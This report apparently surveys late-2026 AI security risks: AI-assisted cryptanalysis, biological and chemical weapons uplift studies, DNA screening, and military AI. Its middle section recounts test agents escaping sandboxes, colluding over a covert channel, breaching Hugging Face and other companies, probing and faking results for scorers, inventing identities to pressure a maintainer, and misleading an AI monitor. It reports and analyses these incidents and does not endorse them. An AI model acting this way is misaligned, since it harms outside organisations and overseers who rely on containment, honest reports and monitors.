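On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the report.

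Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a similar account without naming its sources. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA, which also reviews unreleased models more widely, worried partly that China might steal the work.

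If VandeHei's account is accurate, the public is safe for now partly because nobody has chosen to use the computing power needed to complete an attack. A pause would at least ensure that a thief who broke into an AI company would not find a finished one.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries but argues that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making them. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement. All three have a commercial interest, because Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and the AI companies want to keep developing their models.

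Her argument is strongest for research on the replacements. Finishing an attack on RSA would give defenders little new information, because they already know they must abandon RSA. Stopping work on ML-KEM would be a mistake, since a flaw found in 2027 would be much easier to deal with than one found in 2035, after banks, hospitals and armies had adopted the algorithm.

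## Can AI help people make biological or chemical weapons?

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes materials and skilled laboratory work, whereas an attack on encryption needs little more than the right mathematics and a computer. AI models now outscore most specialists on questions about that laboratory work. In the largest public trial, held in 2025, access to AI models did not help more beginners complete the work, partly because the models gave bad advice. Newer models give better advice.

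AI could help people make these weapons in two ways. General-purpose models, such as chatbots, can advise people with little training, which might increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Biological design tools are trained on DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text, and similar tools exist for chemistry. These tools mostly help experts, who could use them to make a more harmful weapon than anyone could make before.

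### What chatbots know about viruses

Experiments with viruses often fail for reasons that no textbook explains. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built its Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about such failures. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

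The experts' score is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for judging all of them correctly. Someone guessing at six true-or-false statements would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues.

Expert-level advice is dangerous only if people can use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, using AI for some and only the internet for others. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. They did longer computing tasks, typically one each, either with AI or without it, and had up to 13 hours for the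 longest tasks.

Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On two of the three tests below, beginners with AI outscored the experts.

| Test | Beginners, internet only | Experts, no AI | Beginners with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 22.2% | 27.7% | 55–61% (2026 models) |
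| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of 2025 models) |
| Molecular biology | – | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% (2025 models) |

The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so some beginners were asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. AI made no significant difference on a long virology task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. This may mean that much of AI's value is in finding the right source, but refusals by the models and a mistake in the instructions make that result hard to interpret.

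About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. In April 2026, biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had offered steps he had not thought to ask about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm.

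That reply is weaker than it sounds. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio sees a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and trying, probably without success, to piece one together from searches. But a beginner, unlike Relman, often can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether beginners could use AI's advice to do laboratory work. In the study, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease.

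Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that usually block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could use a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how the equipment worked or which materials to choose. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had the internet but no AI. AI did seem to help people grow cells. In that task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

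Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely, but it probably did not triple the chances. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The paper therefore claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

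The result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show than to describe.

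The trial was easier than a real attack in important ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a single project. It was harder in other ways, since a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask a knowledgeable person for help.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The participants might have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the AI misled them. To find out which, SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, as reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The analysis focused on one core task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a decision that needed only a computer.

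Of the 60 people who got that far with AI's help, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so their laboratory work looked like the main problem. But many of the 56 had ordered a mixture of right and wrong pieces and later used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had used the right pieces and a suitable method, so the 12 who finished were 41% of those who could have succeeded, not 21%.

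If good advice had put all 60 people in that position and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who notice an AI's mistake may also be more careful at the bench. Still, some of the failures that looked like clumsiness began with bad advice, and developers can correct bad advice much faster than a beginner can gain years of experience.

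Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. They tested only the models' advice, so we don't yet know how many more beginners would succeed with it. METR (2026) puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology test questions, but says it took four people more than a year, long enough for developers to release several new models.

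### How strong a barrier is practical know-how?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, such as a feel for handling delicate equipment or judging why an experiment has failed. If it can't be learned from text, advice from an AI alone may never be enough to turn a beginner into a weapon-maker.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that this barrier remains strong. AI helps with research and planning, but most later stages are physical and depend on the particular organism. Past weapons programmes relied on experienced teams with institutional support. Political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She found that even well-funded state programmes struggled because their know-how was hard to pass between teams.

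SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think people overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they object to using one name for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and spot common problems takes weeks to months, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills, which students and amateurs often learn.

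The Active Site trial offers some evidence for both sides. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the beginners who had only the internet succeeded. However, hardly anyone completed the whole core sequence, even with eight weeks and unlimited attempts.

Olvera also argues that if an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is under 1%. This assumes a single attempt at each step. Someone who could attempt each step three times would have an 87.5% chance at each and a 39% chance of completing all seven. Repeated attempts take time and money, and they help only if the person can tell what went wrong. Hindustan Times describes that ability as essential and impossible to get from a textbook alone. The Virology Capabilities Test is designed to measure it, and models now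 score well above individual experts on the test.

The disagreement is about whether an attacker could do serious harm with basic skills alone. Jia and colleagues believe so, but they can't publish a convincing demonstration without helping attackers, so outsiders have to take some of their case on trust. SecureBio wrote the virology test, and its staff worked on both the study of beginners and the reanalysis, so other organisations need to repeat this work. However, in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models also outscored experts at advising on failed experiments.

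If a government relies on tacit knowledge to keep people from making biological or chemical weapons, AI is likely to erode that protection. Expert judgement looks like more of a barrier than manual skill, which people learn quickly even without AI, but AI is improving at expert judgement.

### Design tools for experts

The best-known warning about design tools came in 2022 from scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. When they set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it proposed 40,000 in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be more poisonous. The scientists had prepared the demonstration for a Swiss conference on threats to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and they said they had never before thought seriously about misuse of their work.

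The 40,000 molecules pose less of a threat than their number implies. The scientists made none of them, and the predictions of their toxicity may be wrong. Some may be impossible to make or too unstable to store. States already know how to make chemical weapons that are lethal enough for any terrorist, so a new one would mainly help someone avoid lists of controlled substances.

Designing a living thing is much harder than designing a molecule. In March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that AI tools could design simple structures, including toxins, but not a new self-replicating virus. It found that the data needed to train a tool to design such a virus did not exist. It also emphasised that no tool can physically make what it designs.

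Part of that conclusion soon needed qualifying, because researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI to design whole genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. The journal *Science* published the study in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The team had to test about 300 designs to find 16 that worked. They had started from a well-studied natural virus, so the designs were closer to variations on it than to entirely new viruses.

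Such viruses could be very useful to medicine. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that a Californian laboratory says it has already given a patient an AI-made virus to attack antibiotic-resistant bacteria. These viruses are also far from anything that could cause a human epidemic. A researcher can test hundreds of them on a dish of bacteria and see within days which ones work. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment on people, so models have little reliable data on what makes a virus spread through a population. This part of the National Academies' conclusion still holds. The developers of Evo, the family of models used to design the viruses, also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

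General-purpose models now also help experts directly. Anthropic said in August that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. It said the model could give practical support on others, which might help either a medical researcher or someone developing a biological weapon.

The two routes are also beginning to merge. Design tools have been hard for non-specialists to use, but Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can carry out the initial steps for the user. The RAND researchers think this could reduce the expertise needed to use the tools, but recommend further tests of whether agents can produce useful designs.

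### From a design to a weapon

To turn a computer design into a weapon, someone has to make the substance or organism, check that it works as intended, produce enough of it, keep it effective, and deliver it to the victims. People who are good at one of these steps are often poor at another. Checking is especially difficult for a terrorist because a realistic test may attract the police.

A chemical weapon does not multiply, so an attacker needs a large quantity to kill many people and can easily die making it. A contagious biological weapon could spread from a small release, but nobody can aim it or recall it, and it may reach the attacker's own family or country. This risk probably deters most people with a political goal, though not someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

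Automation could reduce the work people have to do. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that any AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own, bought materials for one, or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

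An attack takes much more than laboratory skill, so better skill need not raise the danger by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful at laboratory work.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

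Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so these companies have a chance to notice requests for part of a dangerous virus. The companies began developing software to screen orders in the 2000s, after scientists chemically synthesized a virus in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Screening has been voluntary in the United States for most of the time since.

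On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 framework with stricter rules on synthetic DNA. Life scientists with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the suppliers must check who their customers are, screen orders with software that the standards body NIST has verified, and report suspicious requests. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

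Its main weakness is that it does not apply to companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal funding, and a terrorist is unlikely to have any. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market, and bills in both chambers would do so. In June, researchers, former White House officials and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for the same thing (text in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026).

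Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would have the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the rules to make misuse harder, but found some key terms too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules omit the many benchtop machines already in use. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help against natural epidemics too.

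American screening rules also don't apply abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

AI design tools make screening harder because the sequences they produce may not resemble anything on a list of known dangers. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past suppliers' screening software. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the proteins would be harmful. They also warned the screening companies, which distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The fixes are encouraging, but suppliers will need to keep updating the software.

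Chemical weapons have no direct equivalent of DNA screening, but governments have long monitored the ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors, and it bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. A newly designed poison would still be illegal as a weapon, though customs officers would find it harder to recognise.

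### Britain's laboratory and RAND's layers

On 24 October 2026, Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to defend against biological threats by detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the companies' share is computing, model credits and technical support, so the lab will have less than £300 million in cash.

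The new laboratory's first projects would also help against diseases that have nothing to do with AI, which makes the funding easier to justify while the size of the AI risk is so uncertain. The projects will help less against chemical weapons, because a nerve agent can kill within minutes, leaving no time to develop a treatment after an attack.

Researchers at RAND argue that no single safeguard will be enough and propose four layers: restricting access to dangerous AI abilities, screening purchases of the necessary materials, detecting misuse, and deterring or responding to attacks. If each layer stopped 70% of attempts and their failures were unrelated, fewer than 1% of attempts would get through all four. In practice the failures would overlap, because an attacker skilful enough to deceive a DNA supplier is probably also better than average at deceiving an AI company. Layers help most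 when they depend on different things. For example, someone using a stolen or open-weight model can avoid the AI company's filters but would still have to get past a supplier that checks its customers.

Each layer also hinders legitimate science. Claude Fable 5's filters at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, and Anthropic reduced these false alarms by about 85% in August. The company has since given vetted life scientists wider access. This is a sensible compromise for universities with safety offices, but it may exclude capable researchers in poorer countries whose institutions Anthropic does not know.

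### Lone attackers, small groups and states

"Most people don't want to do terrorism," the researcher David Manheim told Transformer, and those who do rarely have the skill and resources. A chatbot that supplied the missing biological expertise would matter most to a lone beginner. The 2025 trial suggests that the models available that summer did not supply enough of it, but their advice has improved since then, so that result may not apply to current models. DNA screening and customer checks are especially valuable against lone beginners, who have no laboratory, no suppliers and no plausible reason to place an order.

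A lone expert is more worrying than a beginner. In 2001 someone posted letters containing a lethal biological agent to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. About 32,000 others took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Such a person already has the necessary training, equipment and permission, and could use AI to fill gaps outside his speciality. Filters that are relaxed for vetted professionals might not stop him.

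A small group can divide the work and may have more money than a person working alone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a purpose-built chemical plant when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but the gas was impure and the method of release was crude. The cult had also attempted several biological attacks, which killed no one. Its members were skilled enough to use good advice but still needed it, so a group like this may gain more from today's AI than either a beginner or an accomplished expert. Each extra member and purchase would also give the police another chance to notice the group.

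States need a chatbot's help least. They can employ specialists, make their own DNA and build their own laboratories, so screening of DNA orders and AI companies' filters would hardly slow them. They could gain more from design tools and faster research, although the lack of data on how diseases spread among people limits states too. Treaties, intelligence and the fear of retaliation restrain governments more than any safeguard on an AI model.

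A state weapons programme can also kill people by accident. In 1979 dozens of people died in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been downwind of a military plant that had leaked a biological weapon. If AI helped a country develop more of these weapons, or develop them faster, people living near its laboratories could be the first to suffer.

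## Can the AI system itself be the threat?

An AI agent with expert skill can do damage even when nobody is trying to misuse it. It works through many steps without anyone approving each one, and some may break rules its operators thought were obvious. This is why seven of the nine official documents compared earlier include loss of control as a risk. One of them is the September 2026 White House accord, in which AI companies promised to prevent unintended break-ins by their models.

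The usual safeguards against misuse, such as vetting customers and refusing dangerous requests, cannot help if an agent does damage during a company's own tests, before the model has any customers. AISI's *Incident Report*, published after some of the institute's tests went wrong in July 2026, warns that harm can come from agents inside research organisations as well as from people who misuse public models.

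### Errors, overstepping and escape

An agent makes an error when it tries to do what someone asked but gets it wrong, for example by deleting the wrong file. It oversteps when it pursues a goal a person gave it through actions outside its task, which that person did not choose. A lasting escape would be more serious still. The system would keep running where its operators could not shut it down, perhaps after copying itself to computers they did not control.

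Errors are common, and in 2026 agents repeatedly overstepped on real companies' systems. None of the incidents disclosed by September was a lasting escape, because the operators could stop the agents once they noticed, though noticing sometimes took weeks.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must write a working attack that uses a specific flaw in a piece of software. It kept the agents in a sealed environment with no direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some were unintentionally impossible.

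OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

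The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store, then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 data-processing workers in Hugging Face's live systems, took administrator-level control of a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. They went from their first foothold to control across several parts of the network in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face reviewed about 17,600 of their actions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

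Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-based monitoring software. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had told law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model instead.

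The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. OpenAI's investigators also found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had reported missing. They stopped the tests and shut down the research model, but did not find and shut down the last version until 29 July.

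OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the package store, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI repaired the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

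The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports an even earlier sign. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What the investigations concluded

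OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) first reported that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, agents had worked out how to produce the text that would count as proof of success. They did not use it because they expected the scorer to check their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

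METR's other findings are harder to attribute to a badly designed test. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes METR found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people.

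These findings have serious limitations. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic's four cases and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by its Claude models. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. In all four cases the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

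Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise and reached several hundred rows of its data. It continued even though its reasoning had identified the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the earliest case, in January 2026, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

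In AISI's tests, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It shut the tests down within about an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

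The full number of incidents is probably higher. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into a real website during tests by the security company Irregular, again because the site had the same name as a fictional target. Researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on the RubyGems software library and a dormant German wiki. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public.

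### Why hacking skill changes the stakes

On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete, but the agent could not open the online files it needed. It tried and failed to reach the internet by breaking through the package store. By 26 May other agents had got through, and in July they entered another company's systems. If all of OpenAI's models had been as poor at hacking as the first agent, this behaviour would have remained an oddity in the training records.

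Suppose 1,000 agents each try once to leave their test environment. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, there is about a 1% chance that at least one gets out. If better hacking skill raises each agent's chance to 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one gets out rises to 63%, even though the agents are no more inclined to break the rules. If they can share what they learn, one agent's success may let the others get out too.

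Attacking a poorly defended target requires much less skill. Anthropic's first three incidents involved basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In biology, by contrast, an agent that overstepped its task would still need a person or a robotic laboratory to make anything.

### Bad engineering or a general tendency?

On a sceptical reading, these were ordinary engineering failures. Testers told agents to break into computers, removed their safeguards, gave some of them impossible tasks and failed to block their routes out of the test environment. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' aims. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) similarly reports that both companies' models stayed focused on their tests and did not pursue goals of their own. OpenAI later found that its models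 could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said in the summer that two companies' disclosures showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, but cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face case was a publicity stunt, because the victim reported it to law enforcement before anyone had identified OpenAI's agents. Some commentators did suspect a stunt, according to another law firm, Pinsent Masons.

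Some people read the incidents more pessimistically, as evidence of a general tendency that grows with ability. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why so many continued after recognising in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI's records show that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model, and that probing of the surrounding systems also became more common in one of those runs. Training sometimes rewarded these shortcuts because they produced the right result. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

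Anthropic moved towards this view in September. It now thinks Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Researchers re-ran the incident from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was.

Better isolation would have prevented most of the damage, as the sceptics say. But the spreadsheet case is hard for them to explain, because nobody had asked that agent to attack anything. Another OpenAI agent was told to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which the website did not allow, so it took full control of the machine it was working on and changed the time there. Both tasks were faulty, but faulty tasks are also common in ordinary work.

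The evidence that the tendency grows with ability is weaker. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Developers can apparently reduce the tendency in newer models, but 30% is still high. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might make the same claim there and still act harmfully.

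### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The most direct test would give agents solvable tasks, explicit limits and a properly sealed environment. If the sceptics are right, agents should almost never overstep in such a test. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this, since agents overstepped in some runs even though they had the information to solve the task as intended. But nobody had told those agents what they must not do online.

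Researchers could also give models of different ability the same tasks and instructions and count how often each one tries to break the rules. Counting only successful attempts would make a model that is better at hacking look more disobedient, even if it tried no more often.

Nobody yet knows how common the behaviour is in everyday use. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI found unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs, but the two figures are not comparable because AISI gave every agent internet access and also counted unsuccessful attempts. Neither figure comes from normal work with the usual safeguards in place.

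A model's own explanations are not conclusive evidence. Anthropic regrets relying in July on Claude's written reasoning as evidence of its beliefs. In later tests, Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation also misled an AI monitor meant to detect dangerous behaviour.

Investigators therefore need to know how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases and investigate the most serious in depth. Anthropic has since given METR wider access to its staff and transcripts, initially for eight weeks. OpenAI has encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and closed it to researchers, so METR could not re-run the attack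 under different conditions. Experiments of that kind helped change Anthropic's mind about Mythos 5.

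## What changes when rival states and armed groups have these systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to stop their agents once they noticed the break-ins, but a hostile government could send agents with the same skills into another country's networks on purpose. Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd have sorted the security dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide variety of mental work, into five problems:

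- **Wonder weapons:** one state suddenly gains an ability that decides a conflict.
- **Systemic shifts:** AI changes what makes a military or an economy strong.
- **Empowered non-experts:** AI explains to unskilled people how to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** an AI system acts on the world stage outside anyone's control.
- **Instability:** the race to build AGI itself helps to cause a war.

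Most of these problems could arise well before AGI, from a system with a single expert-level skill. Mitre also warns that reducing one problem can make another worse. For example, publishing a model's weights stops any one state from monopolising the model but also makes it available to every armed group.

### A decisive first strike

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many flaws at once that the victim could not retaliate in cyberspace. CSIS repeats a report that Anthropic's Mythos could breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems in "hours". Even if the report is accurate, breaching a system is easier than disabling it at a chosen moment.

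The attacker would also have to succeed almost everywhere. Suppose the victim has 20 separate systems and could retaliate with any one of them. An attacker with a 95% chance of disabling each system has only a 36% chance of disabling all 20. At 99% each, the chance rises to 82%. A flaw shared by all 20 systems would make the attack much easier, so militaries have a good reason to avoid running everything on the same software.

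A nuclear-armed victim could also retaliate with missiles from submarines at sea. A cyberattack alone therefore looks unlikely to disable a major power. A cyberattack that blinded a smaller country for the first day of an invasion is easier to imagine, and it would not need to work perfectly.

### What AI can do in military tasks

The second problem, a shift in the balance of power, depends partly on whether AI can fight better than trained people. Results from the best-known public tests are mixed.

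| Task | Test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dogfight | AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | Program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 | Guns only, and the program always knew its opponent's exact position |
| Real dogfight | X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16, 2023 | Officials did not announce a winner | Safety pilots on board, no live weapons |
| Drone racing | University of Zurich's Swift against three champions, 2023 | Swift won 15 of 25 races | Indoor course that Swift had practised in simulation |
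| Drone racing | Delft University of Technology's drone in Abu Dhabi, 2025 | Drone beat former world champions | Marked course, with no one trying to stop it |
| Recognising tanks | US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | Software about 60% correct, people 84% | Software fell below 30% in snow |

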